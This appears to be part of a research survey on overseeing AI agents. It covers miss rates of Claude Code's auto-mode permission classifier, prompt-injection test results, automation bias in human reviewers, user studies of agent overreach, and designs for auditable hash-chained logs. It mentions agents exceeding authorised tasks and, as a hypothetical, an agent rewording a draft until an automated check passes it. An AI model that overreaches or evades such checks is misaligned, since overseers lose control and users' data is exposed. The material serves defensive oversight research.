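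On Anthropic's public programming interface, through which other companies build agents, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. So people were less often involved in the tasks where mistakes are probably harder to see. Agents may partly make up for this by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

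### Why the classifier's miss rate ranges from 6% to 81%

The 17% miss rate that Anthropic published for real dangerous actions comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it drew attention afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

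Anthropic chose to accept some of the misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The classifier's quick first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, or about 40 calls instead of 850, but raised the miss rate to 17%. In 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the second stage raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%.

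Claude Code's auto mode did far worse in an outside test, missing 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). For the test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the scale of the effect or the level of risk was not. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work, such as removing old branches of code and cancelling jobs.

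Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on a test of 253 actions, 142 of which were unauthorised. Auto mode let 115 of the unauthorised actions through, partly because it doesn't send edits inside the project folder to its classifier. Those edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses.

Of the 91 unauthorised actions that the classifier did review, it still allowed 64, a miss rate of 70.3%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 31.9%. It therefore blocked about 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of authorised ones, so it could barely tell the two groups apart on these requests. A classifier that was merely too lenient would have had few false alarms.

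This fits Anthropic's own misses, which usually involved a mistake about consent. A command to wipe a database looks dangerous in almost any setting, but whether the user has agreed to a particular deletion can depend on facts that aren't in the command.

A made-up example shows how strongly the choice of cases can drive the result. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of obviously dangerous actions and 80% of ambiguous ones. In a test where one case in ten is ambiguous, it misses

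$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 17\%.$$

In a test with only ambiguous cases, the same classifier misses 80%. The published figures can therefore all be accurate. Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's.

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send data out (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
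| Planted, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real dangerous actions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions the classifier reviewed (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70.3% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81.0% |

The tests also used different versions of the classifier. After Ji and colleagues published in April, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, partly because of a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The current version may also handle the ambiguous requests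 better, but an improvement against deliberate attacks doesn't establish that.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that the agent reads. With ten attempts per scenario, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it.

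The effect of a reviewer is easier to see in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In the same evaluation, attacks on Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

How well language models catch errors in finished code also depends on the cases. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an error in the rule for leap years, Claude found all five in every run. When recognizing a bug required specialist knowledge, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In all five reviews of one function that calculated rates, the reviewer raised concerns about whether the data were sorted but missed the incorrect calculation method and declared the code correct.

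A second panel of four models from three families showed the same spread. The experiments were tiny, but they suggest that adding another model won't help much if none of the reviewers has information about what the code is supposed to do.

### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with having people supervise machines. Engineers had automated the routine work in industrial plants and left operators to monitor it. The operators had to step in when the automation failed, which tended to be when the problem was hardest, but they had less practice than before because the machines now did the daily work.

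In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) connect this history to AI agents. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed felt that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". He would need those skills if he later had to judge whether an agent's code is sound.

Automation bias is a separate problem, because it can affect experts whose skills are intact. People who defer to a machine look for less evidence of their own, and how far they defer depends partly on their workload, their trust in the system and how reliable it has been. Good systems are therefore awkward to supervise, because a user who has seen an agent be right 99 times learns that checking is usually a waste of time.

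Approval fatigue comes from repetition and can occur even when people don't particularly trust the machine. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two imaginary automated reviewers, one that sends a person five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth request, the person is primed to click "approve", so the system that sends more requests can produce the worse result.

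Users may approve a permission prompt because they assume the agent that proposed the command knows best, or because they are tired after approving many like it. Sending fewer prompts should help with fatigue, but it won't do much for users who defer to the agent.

Evidence from before the current generation of agents also gives little reason to expect that a person and an AI system will automatically do better together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI system on their own, but adding a person tended to make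 the result worse when the AI system was better.

That pattern depends on how the decision is made. In most such experiments, the person sees the AI system's answer and then makes the final decision, so she can overrule the system when it is right. In the pairing that caught 943 of Anthropic's planted commands, either side could stop the action, so the person could add catches or false alarms but couldn't reduce the number of catches. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" for the case where a person and an AI system together outperform either alone, and treat it as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Less demanding forms include noticing an error and taking over when the system fails.

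The 2024 average is now mainly of historical interest. The experiments predate agents that work through a task over many steps, and participants mostly judged one answer at a time. More recent experiments are closer to the work people now do with agents.

### Recent experiments on human review

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran a controlled study in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent produced correct code. In others it introduced either a silent defect, which passed the pre-merge checks, or a defect that made those checks fail. The researchers recorded what participants clicked and typed, where they looked, and physical signals such as their pulse.

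Participants readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, but they often missed silent defects, and were often highly confident when they did. Those who missed defects were still making an effort, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, some never produced the evidence they needed, and some misinterpreted the evidence they had.

For example, a developer reviewing the repair to the customer search might run the new code, see the right customer appear, and feel that she has tested it. But the original fault affects only customers who share a surname, so searching for someone with a rare name can't reveal whether the fault is still there. She has to think of the case in which the code would fail. An observer who measured only how long she spent on the review couldn't tell whether she had done so.

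Anthropic grants that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is consistent with the 13.6%, which measures typical clicking rather than careful review. But the advice relies on users to know whether they review carefully, and the participants who missed silent defects often felt sure of themselves.

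*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

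Participants who reviewed every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. In a second group, a model screened the actions first and passed on only some of them, which reduced the prompts from 18 to 10. This group blocked 53.9%. The model had passed on all seven overreaching actions, so every failure in this group came from a participant approving one.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), participants chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act. This group blocked the least overreach, 97 of 245 actions (39.6%). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the assistant asked about.

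Yan can't explain why people who had written their own rules approved more. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported a high sense of control.

Overreach in this experiment means going beyond the assigned task, which people may sometimes welcome, so the percentages don't measure error detection alone. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many who approved the call probably understood it and didn't mind.

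The experiment also had no real money or private data at stake. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, that group's difference from the people who approved every action remained statistically significant, but its difference from the group with a model screening actions did not.

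The difference between the 59.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% doesn't show that ordinary consumers are better reviewers than paid software testers, because the studies set different tasks. Yan's participants saw seven overreaching actions among 18, and had just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of routine ones. People have more reason to stay alert when questionable actions appear every few minutes.

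### Changes to the task that have improved detection

Visible failures have the most direct evidence of helping people catch errors. The same people who overlooked silent defects noticed faulty code when a check failed. The interviews also support this, with one user saying that finding a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it" and reminded her to verify things. This is a reason for companies to put effort into tests that show a warning for hidden faults before anyone reviews the code, though someone has to foresee a fault well enough to write a test for it.

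The evidence for sending people fewer prompts is mixed. The fall from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions suggests that long runs of prompts weaken review. Yet Yan's participants didn't block more overreach when a model cut their prompts from 18 to 10. Eighteen actions may be too few to tire anyone, so this result doesn't refute approval fatigue, but it suggests that reducing prompts is not enough if the person still sees no reason to refuse.

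Better prompts might supply that reason. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often uninformative prompts lead to harm.

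Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. These descriptions may have contributed to the fairly high rate of blocking, but every group saw them, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

Standing rules help only when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed. In Yan's simulated day, a rule that the assistant could never read private information would have blocked every overreaching action in that category without blocking anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose it, while 23 chose "ask". Their caution was understandable because they couldn't know what would come up, but it postponed the decision until a point when they were likely to say yes.

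Older research supports making people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These features of a task make people think about the problem before or while they receive the AI's help, for instance by asking for their own answer first. A reviewer of the customer search could write down which cases should fail before she opens the agent's code. It is less clear whether the benefit lasts over hundreds of reviews, since people can learn to click through a forced pause.

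Other proposals are so far supported more by reasoning than by data. Amazon's service for building agents can return an action to a person to change its details or add information before it runs, which requires more than a click. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and ensuring that whoever approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval.

It also recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. This would make Anthropic's experiment a routine check, and its main advantage is that it tests an organisation's own reviewers. The company in the email case could occasionally put another customer's address into a draft and block the draft from being sent. If employees approve most of these drafts, the company learns that its permission prompt offers little protection, without any customer receiving someone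 else's data.

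## What must be recorded so that work can be audited?

People and automated reviewers both let some errors through, so a company must also be able to investigate afterwards. In the email case, the customer's complaint reaches the privacy officer the next morning. She has to find out how a stranger's address got into the reply, whether anyone broke a rule, and who was responsible. How much she can find out depends on what the company's software recorded the day before.

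*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost the same example, an agent that reads customer records and emails information it should not have disclosed. The paper distinguishes three things that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, which an auditor reaches by determining whether the agent complied with policy and who is responsible if it didn't. An audit is the work of reconstructing what happened from records and testing it against a rule. A system is auditable if it produces enough trustworthy evidence for an audit, and the paper's main claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

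### Five ways a log can fail

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as a list with five parts:

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

Here $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ is its context, $\nu$ is the verdict (comply or violate), $r$ is the person or component responsible, and $\sigma$ is whatever protects the record from tampering. Each part needs its own evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity.

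Suppose the company's only rule is that an employee must approve any message that sends customer data outside the company, and an employee approved this one. The log can still be inadequate for the privacy officer's needs in five ways.

Action recoverability fails if the log shows that the agent called the database three times but not what it asked for or received. She can check the approval, but she can't see that the agent opened a stranger's record. Nian and colleagues use two measures here, because a log can mention everything and still be useless. The first is the share of relevant actions that appear at all, which is 4 out of 4 tool calls in this case. The second is the average share of the necessary fields that survive. If each call needs five fields, and the log keeps three of them for the database calls and all five for the email, the result is

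$$\frac{3 \times \tfrac{3}{5} + 1}{4} = 0.7.$$

A log that records every tool call in full still lacks lifecycle coverage if it omits what happened between the calls. For example, an automated reviewer might have rejected the agent's first draft, and the agent might have reworded it until it passed. Without a record of this, an officer auditing the log can't tell whether the agent got around a check.

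If the log records the employee's approval but not its time, an auditor can't tell whether the "only after approval" rule was followed. The employee might not have approved the work until the complaint came in.

To attribute responsibility, the log has to record more than which agent sent the email. The employee may have given the job to one agent, which passed it to a second, which used an outside add-on to pick the records. If the log names only the second agent, the officer can't use it to trace the job back to the employee or to learn that the add-on picked the records.

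Evidence integrity fails if all this information is recorded correctly but kept in a database table that any administrator can edit. The officer may be reading accurate records, but she has no way to show that they are accurate.

These failures are more closely related than the list suggests. If the company had allowed the agent to open only the record of the customer who wrote, the log without database details would also have failed on policy checkability. Nian and colleagues acknowledge such dependencies and treat integrity as the foundation for the other four. They define an execution as auditable when its scores pass a set of thresholds, but they give no guidance on where a company should set them, so for now the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a test.

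### A rule that more logging can't settle

Suppose now that the company's log has no field for approvals at all:

| Time | Actor | Action | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Agent | Search customers | Surname "Keller" |
| 09:14:05 | Agent | Open record | 4471 |
| 09:14:06 | Agent | Open record | 4482 |
| 09:16:40 | Agent | Send email | To customer 4471, contains customer data |

Two sequences of events could have produced these four lines. Either the employee read the draft and clicked "approve" at 09:16:31, or the agent sent the email without asking anyone. Only the first complies with the rule, but the log is the same in both cases, so no analysis of it can show whether the rule was followed. Adding more entries of the same kind, such as every search and email from the past year, would not distinguish the two cases.

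Nian and colleagues state this in general form. A rule $\pi$ needs a set of fields $F_\pi$, which here includes the time the data left and the time of the approval. Checking the rule against a record $\mathcal{L}$ can have three outcomes: comply, violate, or $\bot$, which means that the record can't decide the question. Let $S_\pi$ be the steps that could bear on the rule, and $\widehat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L})$ the fields that the record preserves about step $s_i$. The rule is decidable only if those fields, taken together, include everything the rule needs:

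$$F_\pi \subseteq \bigcup_{s_i \in S_\pi} \widehat{F}(s_i; \mathcal{L}).$$

If one required field is missing from every relevant step, the condition fails and the outcome is $\bot$. The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say that the result is not deep. The two mornings are a better reason to believe the result than the proof is.

The definition is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. If the company's rule also limited emails to existing customers, an email to anyone else would break it, approved or not. An auditor could find that violation without an approval field, but would need the field to confirm that an email complied with the rule.

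Now the company adds the field, and the last line reads:

| Time | Actor | Action | Details | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:16:40 | Agent | Send email | To customer 4471, contains customer data | Employee 17, 09:16:31 |

The approval came nine seconds before the email, so the company complied. If the field had contained 09:18:10 or "none", the company would have violated the rule. If the field were empty, the officer could not tell whether the company had complied, because an empty field could mean that nobody approved the email or that the software failed to save the approval. The software therefore has to write "none" when nobody approves. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of work and suggest that logs may need markers for when each phase begins and ends.

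So an email that disclosed a stranger's address passes the audit. The log has the fields needed to check the rule, but the rule is too loose. The stricter rule is that an email may contain only data from the recipient's own record, and checking it requires the log to include the record number for each piece of data. A rule such as "don't disclose anything that could identify another customer" is harder to check because someone has to interpret the text. Nian and colleagues limit their framework to rules that a machine can check from fields, and leave rules that need interpretation as an open problem.

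### How a chained log reveals changes

One scale for evidence integrity has four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, an append-only log, the system lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them, and auditors must trust it to enforce this. At the third, a hash-chained log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. At the fourth, a signed log, the writer also adds a digital signature to each entry or batch.

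The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, a small change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same string. If $e_n$ is the content of entry $n$ and $H$ is the hash function, the fingerprint of the entry is

$$h_n = H(e_n \,\|\, h_{n-1}),$$

where $\|$ means that the computer joins the two pieces of text. With invented four-character fingerprints, three entries from the email case look like this:

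| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05, opened record 4471 | start | a31f |
| 2 | 09:14:06, opened record 4482 | a31f | 7c02 |
| 3 | 09:16:40, sent email, approved 09:16:31 | 7c02 | e95b |

An administrator might change 4482 to 4471 in entry 2 to hide the second lookup. The fingerprint of entry 2 would then be, say, 58d4, but entry 3 would still contain the old one, 7c02, so anyone who recalculated the chain would find the mismatch. He could put 58d4 into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's fingerprint, and he would have to update every later entry too.

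If the administrator can rewrite the log to its end, he can produce a new chain that is consistent. The change can then be detected only if someone outside his control has a copy of the latest fingerprint. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests lodging fingerprints with an outside timestamping service. The paper's claim that replaying the chain shows that nobody has cut the log short is only partly right. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and only an outside copy of the fingerprint e95b exposes the deletion.

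Signatures make records harder to rewrite, because the administrator would need the secret key used to sign them. An outsider can check a signature without access to the original system. But a company that holds the key can sign an altered record, so who keeps the key matters in a dispute with a customer.

None of this shows that the log was complete or true when the software wrote it. If the agent sent a second email through a route that the logging software doesn't cover, the chain has no entry for it and still passes verification. If a bug wrote "approved" whenever a prompt timed out, the chain preserves the false entry. Signing an old log doesn't help either. As Nian and colleagues point out, a later signature covers only the period after the signing, and someone may have altered the entries before then.

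### A gate that writes its own evidence

The best time to record an action is when it is checked. A code scan before deployment can find that an email tool has no logging, but it can't observe what the agent will do. An investigator working afterwards has only the evidence that survives. A gate that checks each tool call already has the call, the rule it applied and the decision, so built-in oversight can produce much of the evidence for later audits as a by-product.

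Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) built such a gate and describe it in *AEGIS*. It intercepts each tool call before it runs, extracts all the text, compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks and data leaks, and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. It logs every decision with a hash chain and signatures, the top level on the integrity scale. In tests, the gate blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues had compiled from known techniques, and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls.

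Over 1,000 calls, the gate added 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. This is faster than the 53 milliseconds Uchibeke measured for a similar gate, but Yuan and colleagues ran theirs locally, and a company whose gate is on a distant server would wait longer. Their breakdown lists extracting the text, the round trip to the gate, classification and rules, but not writing the log. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another gate with a hash-chained log, reports 0.73 microseconds for that step, so chaining an entry adds almost no delay.

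The 8.3 milliseconds also excludes the time human reviewers take to respond. When the gate holds a call, it stops the agent, checks every two seconds whether a reviewer has answered, and waits for up to five minutes. For a company that wants an employee to approve every email with customer data, the software's delay is negligible compared with the time the employee takes.

The gate doesn't record calls made outside the software it monitors, and its log identifies the agent that made each call but not the full chain of people and agents behind it. If several agents handled the customer's question, the privacy officer would still have to work out who had asked for what.

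### Security findings as a stand-in for auditability

It is much harder to say whether companies' agents already keep adequate records. Nian and colleagues approach the question with Agent Audit, a program that scans source code for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

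Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. The argument has some merit, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may also be able to reach the log. But a tool that accepts dangerous input can still record that input accurately, and a secure tool may record nothing. The number, which they call a proxy, is therefore only loosely related to whether a system keeps trustworthy records.

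The count is also uncertain. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings and classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design, so the same rate may not apply to the six projects, but it is a reason not to treat 617 as a count of real faults. The six projects also include a 2023 simulation of human behaviour and a benchmark for machine-learning experiments, and a company is unlikely to connect either one to its customer records.

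### Recovering authorship when the log is gone

Sometimes an investigator doesn't have the log, because an employee copied an agent's text into a report or an outside supplier runs one of the agents and keeps its own records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to identify which agent wrote each part of a text using only the text itself.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the agent's next word, in a way readers don't notice. An auditor who holds a register of the keys can score each stretch of text against each key and look for the points where the best match changes from one agent to another. In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to the task, reached 74% to 84%. Two language models that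 guessed from the text alone reached only 19% to 32%, but a statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, also without a hidden signal, reached 73% to 77%. The signal's advantage is therefore much smaller over the statistical method than over the language models.

Knowing who wrote a passage is not enough to know who caused a failure. With complete transcripts, the methods tested correctly identified the agent at fault in 33% to 54% of cases. When the researchers removed the agents' names, the rate was at most 4.2% without hidden signals and 21.5% to 24.5% with them. Results that are right less than a quarter of the time can give an investigator a lead, but they don't justify assigning blame.

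The method works only if every agent's operator installs the signal beforehand and behaves honestly, so the signal is another record that someone has to plan for. Heavy rewriting degrades it. In the email case, the signal could show which of two agents wrote the paragraph with the wrong address, but not whether an employee approved it. *Auditable Agents* states the general limit that no later analysis can recover a field if no entry contains it and it left no trace in what survives.

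All three pieces of evidence in that paper, the gate, the scan and the hidden signals, come from tools its authors helped develop. They acknowledge this and say they have not yet carried out a complete audit of any one deployed system. The gate's results are good evidence that a company can keep signed records with little overhead. No one has yet tested whether an investigator with such records reaches the right verdict more often.

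### What the reviewer saw when she approved

An approval field records who agreed and when, but not what the employee saw on her screen. The prompt may have shown only the recipient and the subject line, or it may have shown the whole email with the second customer's address highlighted. Either way, the entry is "Employee 17, 09:16:31", so the privacy officer can't tell from it whether the employee could have noticed the address, as with the two mornings. This matters a great deal for responsibility, because either the employee overlooked a warning or the company never showed her the address.

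The officer might try to reconstruct the screen by feeding the saved email back into the prompt software. That works only if the company still has the same version and settings. The window may have cut off a long message. If a language model wrote the warning, it may write a different one the second time.

A log of actions can also omit what people approved. In Anthropic's experiment, the planted commands appeared only on the screen, so a log of the commands that ran would contain none of the 910 dangerous ones that testers approved.

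It would be better to save the text when it is displayed, along with any warnings, the choices on offer and the software version. A fingerprint of that text can then link the approval to the message that was sent and reveal whether an agent changed the draft after approval. Aegis does part of this by showing reviewers the tool's name, the full contents of the call and the signs of risk, and by adding information about the review to the signed log.

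A copy of the reviewer's screen doesn't show that the reviewer read it. In *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a paper from a workshop on AI and the future of work, Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026) write that oversight is meaningful only when the reviewer has the competence, time, information and authority to challenge the system. The copy records the information the reviewer was shown, and the seconds between the display and the click provide a little evidence about the reviewer's time. Records of single actions don't show whether the reviewer had the competence or authority.

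### Workflow records

Wu and colleagues propose a record of the whole workflow. It describes how people did the work before and what the change was meant to achieve, which tasks and how much authority the agent has, and where people review, override or escalate. It covers what happens when the agent fails, and lists significant errors and actions nobody approved. It also includes the total effort, including time people spend checking and repairing work, and the effects on workers' skills, opportunities to learn and satisfaction.

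For the customer-service team, such a record might show that the agent saves four minutes on each reply but adds three minutes of checking, or that new employees no longer learn to navigate the customer database. The second fact, which a log of tool calls would not show, would help explain why nobody noticed that the draft contained data from the wrong record.

Wu and colleagues use the example of social surveys in which an AI interviewer rephrases questions and adds its own. They want researchers to record the path of every interview, so that they can compare the questions people heard with the ones an ethics board approved. The approved questions are already on file, but the AI may depart from them.

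The proposal is a list of headings, and Wu and colleagues haven't tested it in any organisation. Several of the headings call for judgment. A team leader who wants to keep the agent will probably give a lower estimate of the effort needed to check its work than an employee who does the checking. But they are right that audit trails and sign-offs depend on a reviewer who can still use them, and a company that never records whether its reviewers can will find out only when something goes wrong.

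### Records of models and records of data

Two other designs record information that a gate's log leaves out. The log proposed by Ojewale and colleagues covers the model's history, from training and evaluation to release and later changes of settings. It also has separate entries for human decisions. An approval names the person who authorised a release and any conditions attached, while a waiver records that someone allowed an exception to a normal control, for how long and why. In their example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators can look up which version was live, which settings were active and who had agreed to the rollout, instead of searching email threads.

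*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard that describes where data came from in terms of things, activities and the people or programs responsible. It adds records of an agent's tools, each use of a language model, and the prompt and response. These records link to the data that went in and came out, so an investigator can trace a faulty result back to its source or forward to everything it affected. The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer feeds into its decision about the next, so a mistake can spread through the whole part. The preliminary evaluation shows that this tracing works on a simulated version of the process, but does not measure speed or completeness.

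Applied to the email, the designs compare as follows.

| What the privacy officer asks | Aegis gate | Model audit trail | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records did the agent open? | Yes | Only through links to other logs | Yes, if the company connects the database tool |
| Which data went into the draft? | She has to compare the entries herself | No | Yes |
| Did an employee approve this email? | Yes, if the gate held it for review | No, it records approvals of releases | No |
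| Who approved this version of the model? | No | Yes | No, only the model's name and settings |
| Would a changed entry show? | Yes, chained and signed | Yes, chained, with signatures as an option | No protection in the published design |

A company could combine separate logs if their entries share identifiers, so that the email in one log can be matched to the model version in another. Ojewale and colleagues propose a small common set of fields for this, with additions for each industry. They also suggest that a supplier who won't share its logs could publish a signed reference to an entry with a few harmless details, so that an outsider can confirm the entry exists and hasn't changed.

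Laws that require logging, such as the EU's AI Act, add to the demand for a common format. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a project on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and circulated a draft in 2025. A general standard can make logs easier to compare, but it can't cover every company's rules. To check its rule about the recipient's own record, the company in the email case has to make sure the log includes the record numbers, even if the standard doesn't require them.

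### Privacy, surveillance and storage

The strongest objection to detailed logs is that they copy the data they are supposed to protect. The stranger's address was in the customer database and, by mistake, in one email. A log that keeps the full contents of every tool call adds two more copies, one in the result of opening record 4482 and one in the text of the email. Anyone who breaks into the log, or has a legitimate reason to read it, can see the address.

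The undecidability result partly answers this, because it also shows what a company can leave out of its records. To check that an email contained only data from the recipient's record, an auditor needs the record numbers but not the address. A company can start with its rules, list the fields needed to check them, and keep only those. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which the main log contains fingerprints and redacted summaries, with links to fuller records that have stricter access controls.

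The same arrangement makes it possible to delete personal data from a log that nobody may alter. If the chain contains only a fingerprint of the email, the company can erase the email and still verify the chain. However, someone with the customer list could calculate the fingerprint of every address and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should mix in a random value before it calculates the fingerprint, and erase that value along with the data.

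A log designed around known rules is least useful for unforeseen failures, and finding those is one of the main reasons to review work afterwards. The company didn't know it needed record numbers until an email went wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full contents for a few weeks under strict access, and only selected fields after that. *Auditable Agents* lists redaction, encryption and selective recording as options but does not establish which preserve enough detail for an audit.

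Worker surveillance is a different problem because the fields that are useful to an auditor are the same ones that intrude on employees. A record of what an employee saw, when she clicked and how long she took is good evidence about an approval, but it also tracks her work minute by minute, and a manager could use it to rank staff by speed. That would harm staff and weaken oversight, since employees who know that someone is timing them will click faster, or leave the window open to look careful. Ojewale and colleagues say that the existence of logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should be proportionate and auditable. Their design can record who exported which evidence and when. A company could go further by promising to look at individual review times only when investigating an incident, and to use team averages for everything else. Technology can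 document a breach of that promise, but employees still need a way to act on it.

The cost of storage is the weakest of the three objections. An agent working around the clock at Aegis's limit of 100 calls a minute would make 144,000 calls a day. At two kilobytes an entry, the log would grow by less than 300 megabytes a day. Full tool results can be many times larger, which is another reason to be selective, but few companies would give up an audit to save disk space. Reading the log is harder than storing it. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of entries, and no privacy officer will read those by hand, so the company also needs software to pick out the few that matter.

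## What can monitoring and audit find afterwards?

The privacy officer knew which email to investigate because a customer had complained. Many failures bring no complaint, so a company that wants to find them has to search its traces.

### From traces to a changed rule

Suppose the agent in the email case answers 50,000 customers a month. Monitoring begins with software that gathers the traces in one place. If some traces never arrive, nobody will find the failures in them, so the company should compare the number of traces with the number of emails its mail server sent.

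The company then has to decide whether to read a sample or scan everything. A sample is enough for common faults. If the agent quotes an outdated price in one reply out of twenty, a team leader who reads 100 traces will see about five cases. For rare faults, she would need far more. If a share $p$ of traces contain a serious failure, a random sample of $n$ traces includes at least one with probability

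$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 30 disclosures among the 50,000 emails, a sample of 100 has only a 6% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 5,000.

A model can score all 50,000 traces. The company gives it each trace with a description of the faults to look for, and the model returns a category and a severity. People then review the flagged cases, because even a very good monitor raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare. A monitor that catches 99% of the disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails would flag nearly all of the 30 disclosures, along with about 500 harmless emails. Roughly 17 of every 18 flags would be false.

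*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that gets 99% of each right scores 0.98, while one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how often agents misbehave, so it is good for comparing monitors but doesn't show how many false alarms reviewers will have to read. The paper says false alarms have not been a big bottleneck for similar monitors on OpenAI's own coding traffic, but it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

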